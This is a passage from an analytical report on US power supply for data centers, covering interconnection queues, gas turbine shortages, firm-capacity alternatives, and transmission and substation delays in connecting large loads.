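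The national figures also suggest delays after signing. In 2025, CAISO (California's grid operator) and ERCOT each signed agreements for more than 30 GW, which together exceeds the 53 GW that opened nationwide. The national total with draft or signed agreements rose from 408 GW to 536 GW during the year, although better records may explain part of the increase. If the studies were the main limit, developers would build plants about as fast as grid operators approved them, and this total wouldn't keep growing.

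PJM and NYISO have an obvious incentive to blame others when projects fail after signing a connection agreement, and some of those failures result from the long wait in the queue. During a four-year wait for an agreement, interest rates may rise, a tax credit may expire or the buyer may go elsewhere. Other projects have an agreement but are waiting for the transmission upgrades it requires. Solar projects that have opened in California since 2018 typically did so more than four years after signing, and Rand and colleagues list unfinished transmission among the causes, along with permits and delays in finding buyers.

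### What Order 2023 has changed

Most grid operators used to study connection requests one at a time, in the order they arrived. An early place in the queue was cheap and potentially valuable, so developers filed requests for projects they might never build. FERC issued Order 2023 in July 2023 to replace this system with cluster studies, which evaluate requests in groups and favor projects ready to build.

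Deposits now rise at each stage, and developers who withdraw late face larger penalties. Plants share upgrade costs only within their own cluster, according to projectfinance.law's *FERC Moves to Break the Interconnection Logjam*. This limits how far the cost of a withdrawal can spread. Grid operators that miss study deadlines face fines of only $1,000 to $2,500 a day, according to ACORE's *Fact Sheet FERC Order 2023* (2023). The fine for a study 100 days late would be at most $250,000, no more than the study deposit for one large plant.

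The rules seem to be removing weak projects earlier. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35 months in 2025 and 40 months in 2024, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). In one SPP cluster, 126 projects totaling 28.5 GW left after developers saw the first study results. Early withdrawals are useful because late ones disrupt other projects more. In 2024, more than a third of withdrawals with a recorded stage came during or after the facilities study.

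It is less clear whether good projects are moving faster. The median wait for plants that opened in the first half of 2026 was 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years in 2025, but most of those plants joined the queue well before Order 2023. According to *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform* (Howland, 2026), Advanced Energy United reported "significant progress" on reform in June 2026 but no evidence yet of faster processing.

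### Connect and manage in Texas

ERCOT is exempt from Order 2023 and uses a lighter method called "connect and manage". It lets a plant connect without wider network upgrades and reduces the plant's output when lines are full. Outside Texas, 84 percent of the capacity in the queues has requested a connection that can deliver power even when the grid is congested, so that the plant can count toward capacity requirements. Such a connection often requires upgrading lines far from the plant.

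For example, if 3 GW of wind and solar plants share a line that can carry 2 GW, ERCOT can connect all of them and cut their combined output by up to 1 GW on a sunny, windy afternoon. The owners lose some sales, but they start selling power years earlier than if they waited for a bigger line.

Developers in Texas get a connection agreement in about 23 months on average, compared with about 35 months for similar connections elsewhere, according to Rand and colleagues. By the end of 2024, 22 percent of the capacity requested in Texas from 2000 to 2019 was operating, compared with 13 percent nationally. Texas also has good sites for wind and solar, so its connection method may not explain the whole difference.

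Other grid operators can't get the same speed just by offering a lower grade of connection. Many already do, but those connections take 35 months on average, compared with 36 for the higher grade. They would probably also have to change how they study projects and pay for upgrades.

Connect and manage is also better at adding energy than at guaranteeing supply on the evening when power is scarcest. If the transmission line that carries a plant's power is already full, the plant adds nothing at that moment, even if it is running. This is less of a problem for batteries and gas plants, which developers can more easily build near customers.

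### Fast tracks

MISO, PJM and SPP have created temporary programs that let selected plants skip the ordinary queue. MISO's program, which FERC approved in July 2025, requires full control of the site, a buyer for the power, and written confirmation from the state or local regulator that the area needs the plant, according to the Illinois Power Agency's *MISO Expedited Resource Addition Study Request for Stakeholder Feedback* (2026). MISO studies these projects one at a time to avoid the restudies that withdrawals cause when projects are studied in groups.

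By September 2026, MISO's fast-track program had 58 projects totaling about 29 GW, and 38 of them had completed agreements, according to T&D World's *MISO Launches Fifth ERAS Cycle to Fast-Track New Power Generation*. Those agreements came much faster than the usual three years or more, but the plants still have to be built. NERC calculated that MISO's reliability risk would fall to normal after 2027 if about 25 GW of the program's plants opened on time, according to T&D World's *NERC Analysis Indicates Reduced Risk in MISO Under Assumed Resource Additions*. The calculation used old demand forecasts, and NERC warned that equipment, pipelines and permits could delay the plants.

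Utilities in MISO's region expect to add 15 GW of accredited summer capacity a year through 2031, including about 4 GW a year from the fast track, according to T&D World's *Large-Load Interconnection Requests Surge Across Regional Power Grids*. That looks very optimistic, since MISO added only 3.6 GW in the past year, before subtracting closures.

PJM opened its Expedited Interconnection Track in July 2026 and will approve up to ten projects a year through 2027. It expects projects to reach agreements within 10 months and start operating within three years. The first three projects are two batteries totaling 1,660 MW and a 455 MW upgrade to a gas plant, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Accepts First Expedited Interconnection Track Projects* (2026). At PJM's ratings, the three projects would supply about 1.3 GW at peak demand from mid-2029, less than a fifth of the shortfall in the July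 auction.

SPP's program won FERC approval too, and SPP is using it as a stopgap while it overhauls its ordinary process.

#### Whether fast tracks favor gas

Critics object that these programs let gas plants jump ahead of wind, solar and batteries that have waited for years. Gas made up about three-quarters of the 26.6 GW that first applied to MISO's program, according to Utility Dive. It made up 83 percent of the program's fourth group, according to Modo Energy's *MISO ERAS Cycle 4*. The environmental group Clean Wisconsin and others are challenging FERC's approval of the program in federal court.

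The gas share may reflect which companies could get places as much as which plants MISO wanted. All 45 projects in the first four groups used places reserved for utilities and other companies that supply customers. In the fifth group, independent developers took 10 of the 15 places, and batteries rose from 6 to 32 percent of capacity, according to Modo Energy's *MISO ERAS Cycle 5*.

PJM's rules favor plants with high accreditation ratings. Each project must supply at least 250 MW of accredited capacity, which takes about 330 MW of gas, 440 MW of four-hour batteries or 3,600 MW of solar. The requirement practically excludes solar, but it matches PJM's need for supply at peak demand. A stronger objection to prioritizing gas is that a quick connection agreement saves little time if the developer then waits years for a turbine.

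There may also be faster ways to add capacity. A solar farm with permission to send 200 MW to the grid doesn't use its connection after dark, so a battery beside it could send power through that connection then. Brattle's *MISO Resource Adequacy Needs and Impacts of the Proposed ERAS Process* (2025) estimates that MISO could add 26 GW of accredited capacity without further network upgrades. More than half would come from sharing connections this way, and the rest from replacing old plants on the same sites and from customers who cut their demand.

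Fast tracks could also slow the ordinary queue by taking up engineers' time. MISO's older groups of projects still total about 125 GW. In November 2026, FERC approved changes to speed up studies of these projects after MISO warned of delays (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*).

### How much could open each year

Capacity with draft or signed agreements gives a rough estimate of what could open over the next several years. The table applies PJM's ratings to the main plant types, treating all gas as combined-cycle and all storage as four-hour batteries.

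| Type | Draft or signed (GW) | Accredited GW if all of it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 247 | 17 |
| Storage | 165 | 94 |
| Wind | 73 | 27 |
| Gas | 46 | 34 |
| Total | about 530 | about 172 |

Of the capacity with agreements signed between 2000 and 2021, 42 percent was operating by the end of 2024, and another 15 percent was still active or on hold. If the past is a good guide, between 42 and 57 percent of capacity with signed agreements should eventually open. The median project takes about three years after signing, but many take longer, so the estimate spreads the openings over four to six years.

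| Assumptions | Share that opens | Years to open | Nameplate GW per year | Accredited GW per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 42% | 6 | 38 | 12 |
| Middle | 50% | 5 | 54 | 17 |
| High | 57% | 4 | 76 | 25 |

The middle estimate almost exactly matches what opened in 2025. Zhang and Talley count only 488 GW with signed agreements, which would lower all three estimates by about a tenth. The high estimate probably overstates the accredited capacity, because more than half of it comes from batteries, whose ratings will fall as more open. New requests suggest a similar pace for later years. If 13 percent of the 481 GW requested in 2025 eventually opens, it will add about 63 GW, mostly around 2030.

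Subtracting plant closures of 3.5 to 8 GW a year from the middle estimate leaves a net gain of 9 to 14 GW at the peak. That would roughly cover the growth implied by EIA's forecast but less than half of the 33 GW a year in the utilities' forecasts.

Developers would have to open roughly 110 to 130 GW of this mix a year to match the utilities' forecasts. Projects with signed connection agreements could support that pace for less than three years, even at the highest completion rate in the table. The queue would then become a national limit unless grid operators signed agreements much faster.

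PJM could see a large increase in new capacity after 2030. Its new group had 617 projects totaling 169 GW when studies began in September 2026, including 81 GW of gas and 50 GW of storage, according to PJM Inside Lines' *Over 600 Projects Enter Phase 1 of PJM’s New Interconnection Process* (2026). Under PJM's ratings, the group has about 108 GW of accredited capacity. If the group shrinks as much during the studies as Transition Cycle 1 did, and half of the rest is built, it would add about 23 GW. At the historical completion rate of 13 percent, it would add 14 GW. Those amounts would cover two to four years of PJM's forecast growth in peak demand. Agreements are due in 2028 and construction takes about three years, so most of the plants wouldn't open until around 2031.

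## How long new gas plants take, and what other firm power could come sooner

A developer who orders a large gas turbine in December 2026 will probably not open a plant with it until 2032 or 2033. Most gas plants that open sooner will use turbines that utilities and developers have already ordered or reserved. Those turbines could raise yearly gas additions from about 6 GW in 2026 to around 23 GW in 2030, or 35 GW at most. The nuclear and geothermal projects due by 2030 are much smaller. Solar and batteries will therefore be the main new supply in the meantime, though they are much better at meeting demand on a summer evening than through a dark week in January.

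### From order to first power

A simple-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine that spins a generator. A combined-cycle plant also uses the turbine's hot exhaust to make steam, which drives a second turbine. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo rates one of its gas turbines at 78 MW and 36.9 percent efficiency in simple cycle, according to Power Magazine's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026). The smallest combined-cycle plant that uses it produces 120 MW. The steam increases output by about half without using more fuel, which implies an efficiency of about 57 percent.

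The table gives rough timings for a 1 GW combined-cycle plant whose developer starts every step in December 2026. The permit and pipeline times are typical ranges and vary a lot by state.

| Step | Time needed | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit and state approval of the site | 1–2 years | 2028 |
| Pipeline connection | 2–4 years | 2029–2030 |
| Generator queue, up to a signed agreement | over 3 years | 2030 |
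| Turbine reservation, manufacture and shipment | 4–5 years | 2030–2031 |
| Site work and testing after the turbine arrives | 1.5 years | 2032–2033 |

The first four steps can run at the same time, so the slowest one sets the date, and for a new order that is usually the turbine. In August 2026 Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, one of the three largest makers, was discussing 2030 or 2031 deliveries with new customers, according to Power Magazine. GE Vernova, the largest US maker, expects a big turbine to need about 18 months of site work after shipment. Crews can pour foundations and install some of the steam equipment before the turbine ships.

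Estimates of the wait for a gas turbine differ, partly because they cover turbines of different sizes. Utility Dive reports a wait of three years or more at Germany's Siemens Energy. S&P Global's *US Grid Outlook 2026* (2026) gives four years or more. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), the head of Mitsubishi's power business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa puts the wait at five years or more, up from two just after the pandemic.

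Getting a grid connection takes almost as long as getting a turbine. Projects usually take more than five years from connection request to operation, so a developer who applied in December 2026 would probably not open a plant before 2032. Getting the turbine two years sooner might bring the opening forward by only a year or less, unless the plant got onto a fast track for connection or reused the grid connection of a closed coal plant.

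#### Pipelines

A 1 GW combined-cycle plant running at full output burns roughly 150 million cubic feet of gas a day. If a large pipeline with spare capacity passes nearby, the developer needs only a short branch line. Otherwise a pipeline company has to expand the system, and for an interstate line it needs FERC's approval first. In the worst cases, this takes far longer than getting a turbine. The developers of the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which runs from West Virginia into Virginia, applied to FERC in 2015 and opened it in 2024 after years of lawsuits.

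The plant also needs a contract that guarantees gas delivery on the coldest days, when homes are drawing on the same pipelines for heating. Without one, a completed and connected plant can run short of fuel when the grid needs its power most.

#### Cost

John Ketchum, chief executive of the power company NextEra Energy, said in 2025 that a combined-cycle plant cost about $2,400 per kW to build, up from $785 in 2022. Turbine prices have risen further since then. GE Vernova's new contracts cost 10 to 20 percent more than comparable ones did at the end of 2025, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. The turbine is only part of the cost of a plant, so the total may not have risen as fast.

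Simple-cycle plants usually cost less to build than combined-cycle plants because they have no steam equipment. In 2025 the utility Dominion Energy estimated $1.47 billion for a 944 MW simple-cycle plant in Chesterfield, Virginia, or about $1,560 per kW. Construction is also shorter, perhaps by a year, but developers wait just as long for turbines because both types of plant use the same large ones. Simple-cycle plants also burn about 50% more gas per unit of electricity, which matters much more for a plant that serves a data center all year than for one that runs only when the grid is most strained.

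None of these costs would stop a well-funded data center. At $2,400 per kW, building enough combined-cycle plants to get 1 GW of accredited capacity in PJM costs $3.2 billion, about a tenth of the cost of a 1 GW AI campus.

### How many turbines can reach US plants

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines. One of them, GE Vernova, planned to reach a production rate of 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026 (GE Vernova, 2026). By the end of that quarter it had 122 GW under contract (Zonebourse, *GE Vernova*, 2026), almost twice the 62 GW it reported a year earlier (GE Vernova, 2025). Orders still far exceed deliveries. In the second quarter the company signed contracts for 20 GW and shipped 3 GW (Jaffe, 2026).

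Turbines "under contract" include both firm orders, which are purchases, and slot reservations, which hold a place in the factory's schedule in return for a deposit. Siemens Energy has described deposits of 10 to 20 percent, which the customer loses if it doesn't buy the turbine. In July 2026, reservations made up more than half of GE Vernova's total under contract.

Mitsubishi doesn't give its yearly output in gigawatts, but its order book allows an estimate. In the quarter to June 2026, it booked 10 large turbines while its backlog rose by six, from 74 to 80. So about four turbines left the backlog, a pace of roughly 7 GW a year.

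| Maker | Output now (GW a year) | Under contract | Delivery for new orders | Planned expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 20 | 122 GW | 2030–2032 | 24 GW a year in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 15–16 | 95 GW | 2029 or later | from 35 large turbines a year to over 50 by fiscal 2028 |
| Mitsubishi | about 7 | 35 GW, firm orders only | 2030–2031 | twice the fiscal 2024 level by fiscal 2030 |

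At today's pace, each maker has five or six years of orders to fill. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, expects to have at least 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, which would nearly sell out the company's production through 2032.

#### The US share

US customers placed about half of the world's recent gas turbine orders. They ordered 51 GW in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026), and Mitsubishi counts 96 GW worldwide. The chief executive of Siemens Energy also expects about half of future demand to come from the US.

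The US share of turbines now leaving the factories is smaller, because customers ordered them years ago and US orders never exceeded 11 GW a year in the long slump that lasted through 2023. The US share of Siemens Energy's orders, which include grid equipment as well as turbines, rose from nearly 29 percent in fiscal 2025 to 41 percent in fiscal 2026, going by the totals in *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı* (2026), a Turkish news report. A third of turbine output is therefore a reasonable central guess for the US share over the next few years, and half is close to the most the country could get.

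The next table estimates how much capacity those shares would allow. It assumes that plants open 18 months after their turbines ship and that the makers expand on schedule, with Siemens Energy reaching about 22 GW a year and Mitsubishi about 9 GW by 2029. The makers' figures seem to exclude the steam turbines that customers add, since Mitsubishi's average of about 440 MW per machine is typical of a large gas turbine alone. The US columns therefore add a quarter for steam turbines, assuming that half of the gas turbine capacity goes into combined-cycle plants.

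| Year plants open | Output of the three makers 18 months earlier (GW) | US gas plants with a third of it (GW) | US gas plants with half of it (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 35 | 15 | 22 |
| 2028 | 45 | 19 | 28 |
| 2029 | 51 | 21 | 32 |
| 2030 | 56 | 23 | 35 |
| Total | | 78 | 117 |

Even the lower column is probably too high for 2027, because US customers were ordering so little when those machines entered the backlog. For the whole period it looks about right, since S&P Global expects roughly 80 GW of new US gas capacity through 2030.

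Smaller turbine makers would add a little capacity. Ansaldo, which had been out of the US generation market for more than 30 years, is to deliver eight 78 MW turbines to a Texas data center project, starting in 2027.

Some US turbines will never serve the public grid. About a fifth of GE Vernova's contracted capacity in July was for data centers, and a SoftBank project in Ohio has a contract for nearly 8 GW. By contrast, utilities and independent power producers placed 94 percent of Mitsubishi's new turbine orders in 2024 and 2025, according to *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities* (Penrod, 2026).

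### Why the makers expand cautiously

US customers ordered 66 GW of gas turbines in 2000, but the market then collapsed and stayed weak for two decades. A company that had built factories to meet peak demand would have had little use for them afterward. Turbine makers also remember a more recent downturn, when GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business in 2017 after demand for large turbines fell again.

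The three makers plan to be able to ship a little over 60 GW a year by 2030. Worldwide orders averaged 30 GW a year in the decade before the pandemic, so a return to that level would leave about half of their capacity idle.

Turbine makers disagree on how long the boom will last. Mitsubishi expects world orders to average about 70 GW a year over the next five years, well below the 2025 level. Siemens Energy expects 110 to 120 GW, made up of a "base market" of 70 to 80 GW, driven largely by countries replacing coal, and additional demand led by data centers, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). The two companies' forecasts for ordinary demand are close, and most of the gap between their totals comes from AI demand. Planned output of 60-odd GW would not quite cover the base market. The makers are in effect adding only as much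 capacity as they could keep busy if the data center boom ended, and letting AI customers compete for places in line.

Turbine makers also profit from the shortage. Siemens Energy's chief executive says the company puts "value over volume", and customers are paying extra for early delivery. A maker that expanded quickly would lose some of that premium and risk having too much capacity in the next slump. GE Vernova has reduced its risk by expanding inside existing factories and paying for it with customers' deposits.

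Mitsubishi's expansion target has slipped too. In September 2025 the company aimed to double its turbine capacity in two years, according to The Japan Times (2025). A year later it aimed to double the 2024 level by fiscal 2030, according to ITHome's *三菱重工：美国 AI 数据中心需求推动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026). Utility Dive's *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW* (2026) reports that Mitsubishi also doesn't plan to double the orders it takes immediately.

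Money alone wouldn't remove the limit quickly. The hottest parts of a turbine need specialized castings, and existing plants need replacements for those parts. GE Vernova had 130 turbines of its largest model running in July 2026 and another 195 under contract. Each one that runs around the clock needs a major overhaul about every four years. New factory equipment typically takes 6 to 12 months to reach its planned output.

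Turbine supply can grow by around 10 percent a year on current plans. That rate supports the ceiling argument's third premise for the rest of this decade, though it reflects three companies' decisions about risk as much as a physical limit. GE Vernova raised its target to 30 GW in July 2026 and says it isn't treating that as a cap. If orders stay near 100 GW a year through 2027, the others may well raise their targets too, but most of the extra turbines would reach plants after 2030.

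### The gas plants now planned

Very little gas capacity is opening now. Developers told EIA in its February survey that they planned to add 6.3 GW in 2026. S&P Global's July count was 7.7 GW, against 6 GW of gas retirements.

Proposals have grown much faster. Gas capacity in the generator queues rose 86 percent in 2025, to 253 GW, according to the American Public Power Association. S&P Global's *US Interconnection Queues See Natural Gas Surge as Renewables’ Share Declines* (2026) separately reports a rise of nearly 68 percent in the year to June 2026. Gas makes up 46 percent of the queue in the part of the Southeast that has no regional grid operator.

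At the turbine supply estimated for 2030, building all 253 GW would take 7 to 11 years. Only 18 percent of that capacity, about 46 GW, had a draft or signed connection agreement at the end of 2025. That is enough for roughly two years of construction at the 2030 pace, so grid operators will have to approve many more gas plants by about 2028 if the turbines are to be used.

Plans that developers report to EIA are a stricter measure than the queues. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) analyzes these reports for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that favors clean power. At the start of 2025, developers planned 51.6 GW of fossil plants, nearly all gas, which was more than in 2016 and about three times the 2022 low. They canceled 1.5 GW of this during the year, or 2.9 percent, compared with a 4.7 percent cancellation rate for wind, solar, batteries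 and other clean projects.

A low cancellation rate in one year is weak evidence that the plants will open on time, but it suggests that developers who get this far are serious. Anyone holding a turbine slot also has a deposit to lose. Mitsubishi's chief executive, Eisaku Ito, has argued that utilities would still need most of their planned plants if some data center demand failed to appear, because demand is growing for other reasons too. Mitsubishi profits from that belief, but its customer list offers some support for his argument.

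The 51.6 GW is also well below the 78 GW that a third of turbine output would support from 2027 to 2030. Developers ordered another 69 GW of turbines between January 2025 and March 2026, so the list of planned plants has probably grown considerably since. Many of the plants with newer turbine orders will open after 2030.

#### What this adds at the peak

Opening 23 GW of gas plants in 2030 would add about 17 GW of accredited capacity at PJM's rating, compared with about 4 GW from the gas plants likely to open in 2026. If everything else stayed at the 2026 pace, the net national gain at the peak would rise from 10–18 GW to about 23–31 GW a year. That would be close to the 33 GW a year that utilities forecast and about twice the growth that EIA's outlook implies. If the country got half of the world's turbine output, it would reach the utilities' figure.

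On these numbers, the shortage of new gas plants is worst from 2027 to 2029. A region that needs firm capacity in those years has to get it from gas plants already under construction or from other sources.

### Upgrades, nuclear power and geothermal

Existing plants are usually the quickest source of firm capacity. Owners can raise a gas plant's output by fitting better blades or other new parts, often during a planned shutdown. But the parts come from the same companies that make new turbines, and Strazik says new equipment could sometimes take priority over upgrades in the near term.

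Nuclear plants offer more. Operators can replace pumps, turbines and other equipment so that a reactor safely runs at higher power, with gains of about 2 to 20 percent. An executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025 set a goal of 5 GW from such upgrades by 2030, or about 5 percent of the existing fleet's capacity. The upgrades may fall short of that goal because each one needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and most of the work has to wait for a refueling shutdown.

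By the end of 2025, companies had announced plans to restart three closed reactors: Palisades in Michigan, the former Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania and Duane Arnold in Iowa. Together they would supply about 2.2 GW, with restarts planned between 2026 and 2029. Few others could be restarted, because owners have dismantled most of the other reactors that closed in recent decades.

Enhanced geothermal plants pump water through engineered fractures in hot rock deep underground and use the heat to generate electricity at all hours. The technique could work in many places without natural hot springs, and it uses drilling methods and crews from the oil and gas industry, but it is still small in scale. As of 2025, the leading developer, Fervo Energy, planned to open 100 MW at its Cape Station site in Utah in 2026 and reach 500 MW by 2028. Even if that capacity then doubled every year, it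 would total only 2 GW in 2030.

Newly built reactors will arrive too late to matter this decade. Developers have reported plans to EIA for 2.2 GW of nuclear capacity due in 2032, according to Taylor and Reolfi. The most recent large US reactors, two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, also supply about 2.2 GW. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, or over $13,000 per kW.

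| Source | Capacity by 2030 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades to operating reactors | up to 5 GW | federal goal |
| Restarted reactors | 2.2 GW | announced plans |
| Enhanced geothermal | 0.5–2 GW | one developer's plan, and a fast-growth case |
| New large reactors | none | 2.2 GW due in 2032 |

Together, these sources would add at most about 9 GW over several years, which is how much utilities expect peak demand to grow in a little over three months. They can still be decisive for a single data center, since one restarted reactor could supply most of a 1 GW campus.

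### Solar and batteries until the gas arrives

Solar farms and batteries take 18 to 36 months to develop, according to S&P Global, and their components are readily available. They also make up most of the capacity that had a draft or signed connection agreement at the end of 2025, with about 412 GW, nine times as much as gas. A developer who owns one of those agreements can skip the slowest part of the process.

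At PJM's ratings, 1.5 GW of four-hour batteries and 2 GW of solar count as about 1 GW of accredited capacity, the same as 1.33 GW of combined-cycle gas. If the battery and solar projects already had their agreements, they could open in 2028 or 2029, about four years before a gas plant ordered at the same time. That head start is the strongest reason to expect growth to continue during the turbine shortage.

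Serving a steady load from solar and batteries alone is much harder. A 1 GW data center uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day. In December the national solar fleet averages only about 13 percent of its capacity, so the data center would need 7.6 GW of panels to meet its demand on an average December day, before battery losses. It would also need around 16 gigawatt-hours of storage to run through the night.

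If a storm cut solar output to 30 percent of the December average for three days, the panels would produce about 7 gigawatt-hours a day, 17 less than the data center needs. Covering the three-day shortfall of about 50 gigawatt-hours would take over 13 GW of the batteries that developers now install, all fully charged when the storm began. That is more than half of the battery capacity planned for the entire country in 2026.

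Wind helps because it often blows hard in winter and at night, but cold spells can bring little wind or sun. Batteries large enough to cover them would sit unused for most of the year. A simple-cycle gas plant that runs for ten days a year covers them far more cheaply, with small fuel costs, though it still needs a turbine. Solar and batteries can therefore save a lot of gas and replace the turbines a region would otherwise build for summer evenings, but they replace few of the ones it needs for a long winter storm.

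Existing gas and coal plants can, for a while, supply power in the winter weeks when solar and batteries fall short, which is one reason their delayed retirements matter. Each gigawatt of data center load that connects on the basis of new solar and batteries increases demand on these older plants in those weeks. A region could add load this way through 2028 or 2029 with little trouble in summer, but its spare capacity in a severe January would shrink each year until the new gas plants opened.

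## Power lines, substations and permission to connect a data center

A region can have enough power plants and still be unable to supply a new 1 GW data center because the lines and substations near the site are already full. In Northern Virginia, a large new connection takes about four years under the local utility's usual process, including roughly three years for equipment and construction. FERC is pressing grid operators to speed up the studies that come first, but that would probably save less than a year. Politics can add further delay, as in Texas, where the governor halted new data center connections in August 2026. The halt was apparently still in force in late November.

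### Why power may not reach the site

Suppose three high-voltage lines, each able to carry 1 GW, supply a suburb whose demand peaks at 1.6 GW. Planners require the grid to keep working after the sudden loss of any one line, so they can count on only 2 GW of the lines' combined 3 GW. That leaves room for 0.4 GW of new demand, too little for a 1 GW data center campus. If the campus were connected anyway, losing one line at the peak would push 2.6 GW through the other two, 30 percent more than they can carry, and the wires would overheat and sag. New power plants outside the suburb wouldn't help, because their output would have to come in over the same lines.

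Low voltage can limit a line before heat does. A line's reactance, which is its opposition to alternating current, makes the voltage at the far end drop as the load grows. Eventually the voltage drops so fast that drawing more current delivers less power, and the local grid can collapse. In the simplest case, the most a line can deliver is the square of its voltage divided by twice its reactance. For a 50-mile line at 230 kilovolts (kV) with a reactance of 40 ohms, that is about 660 MW. Planners usually keep voltage within about 5 percent of its target, which lowers the limit to about 390 MW. A 500 kV line with the same reactance could deliver almost five times as much. Capacitor banks and other equipment that supports the voltage at the far end raise the limit without a new line.

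The campus also needs substations. Their transformers reduce the voltage to a level the site can use, and their circuit breakers disconnect faulty equipment in a fraction of a second. If each transformer handles 100 MW, a 1 GW campus needs ten, plus spares.

A load study tests all this in a computer model of the local grid with the new site added. Engineers remove lines and transformers from the model one at a time and look for overloads and low voltage. They also check that the breakers can interrupt the strongest possible fault current and simulate what happens if the site suddenly stops drawing power. Balch & Bingham's *FERC's Regional Path for Large-Load Integration* (2026) adds that several campuses in one electrical area can change how much voltage support and transmission the area needs, so the result for one site depends on which others go ahead.

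Data centers can cause problems for the grid when they disconnect suddenly. A fault on a line makes the voltage dip briefly, and data centers often respond by switching to their own batteries and generators, which leaves the grid with too much generation for the remaining load. In July 2026, a transmission line in Northern Virginia failed and a large amount of data center load abruptly left the grid, according to Oladimeji (2026). PJM has since proposed rules that would require data centers to stay connected through such disturbances.

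Loudoun County, at the center of Northern Virginia's data center industry, ran short of transmission lines while the wider region still had plenty of power plants. In July 2022, the utility Dominion began telling companies that power for some new sites in the county would arrive years late because of transmission bottlenecks. Data Center Frontier's *Dominion Resumes New Connections, But Loudoun Faces Lengthy Power Constraints* reports that Dominion later resumed connections with less power than companies had expected, and that the constraints would probably last until new lines opened in 2026. With plants still plentiful, PJM's capacity auction for 2024/2025, held a few months after the first warnings, closed at less than a tenth of the July 2026 price.

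### From request to connection in Virginia

The head of Dominion's data center practice described the utility's connection process in a January letter to PJM (Blackwell, 2026). A developer first needs control of a site and an engineered plan for it.

| Step | What the developer commits | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering study | $250,000 deposit, with no obligation to continue | 9–12 months |
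| Construction agreement | Repayment of Dominion's spending if the project is canceled, and deposits on equipment | up to 6 months to request and sign |
| Equipment and construction | As above | about 3 years from the equipment order |
| Service agreement | A contracted capacity, backed by collateral | signed before power flows |

These steps take a total of 45 to 54 months. In 2024, Dominion warned that data centers above 100 MW could wait longer, up to seven years, according to Bloomberg's *Data centers face seven year wait for power hookups in Virginia* (2024). Axios (2024) reported that this added one to three years to a process that had usually taken three to four. Blackwell's letter describes typical steps rather than the worst case, so it isn't evidence that waits have shortened.

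A power plant's developer applies to the grid operator to connect, while a data center's developer usually applies to the local utility. The grid operator PJM has no large-load queue of its own, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). Utilities tell PJM how much large load they expect, and PJM adds what it finds credible to its demand forecast. For the 2027 forecast, PJM required utilities to ask their customers about duplicate requests elsewhere and to report which contracts are firm.

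A power plant's withdrawal can raise costs for other developers, but if a data center withdraws after a utility has built lines for it, ordinary electricity customers may have to cover the cost. Utilities generally have a duty to serve customers in their territory, so if a data center would overload the grid, the utility normally plans an upgrade and gives it a later connection date.

Dominion's contracts give a rough idea of how fast it can connect data centers. By July 2025 it had contracts with them for 47 GW, of which 9.8 GW was connected, 7.1 GW was under construction and 30.1 GW was at the engineering stage. According to Oladimeji's figures, the total has since grown to about 53 GW. If the 7.1 GW takes three years to build, Dominion is connecting around 2.4 GW of contracted capacity a year.

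Load could grow faster than that for a while, because the sites already connected drew only 4 GW at the 2025 peak, about two-fifths of their contracted capacity. If they eventually draw 80 percent of it, they will add nearly 4 GW without any new connection agreements. So even with long waits for new sites, load at existing ones could grow for several more years if the lines that serve them can carry the extra power.

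### Waits in other markets

In Texas, ERCOT's first group study of large loads is called Batch Zero. Developers left out of it have to wait for the next one, due to start around June 2027. The state's pause may delay both studies.

In Santa Clara, California, two finished data centers with room for almost 100 MW stood empty in late 2025 because the city's utility couldn't yet supply them. The utility planned to finish upgrading its lines and substations in 2028. These buildings are unusually clear evidence of a grid limit because they were already built and paid for.

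SPP lets large loads connect early if they accept non-firm service while SPP arranges permanent supply. They can keep this service for up to seven years, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). This limit suggests SPP expects some upgrades to take about that long.

### Transformers, breakers and lines

The three years between order and connection in Dominion's process are roughly consistent with the waits for equipment. Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. Buyers of high-voltage circuit breakers have also waited two to three years. A developer can save time by ordering transformers before it has a site, and a utility can keep spares, but both risk paying for equipment they don't need.

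Planning a single substation can take more than a year before construction starts. Dominion Energy's *Dominion Local Plan* (2025) describes one for a data center complex in Bristow, Virginia. Dominion presented the need for the substation at a meeting in March 2023 and its solution at another 16 months later, in July 2024. The customer's local utility asked for service by May 2026. The complex would draw 0.7 MW at first and 111 MW in 2029. For a data center in Stafford County, the two meetings were 22 months apart, according to Dominion Energy's *Dominion 2026 Submission of Supplemental Projects for Inclusion in the Local Plan* (2026).

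Long lines take far longer. Developers proposed the 550-mile SunZia line, which carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and started building it in 2023. Grid Strategies counted 55 miles of new line at 345 kV or above in 2023 and 322 miles in 2024, down from an average of about 1,700 miles a year from 2010 to 2014.

The slow pace of power line construction matters most for electricity that has to travel far, such as output from remote wind farms or emergency imports from a neighboring region. A campus beside a strong existing line may need only a few miles of new wire, so the total mileage built nationally is a poor guide to how many data centers can connect.

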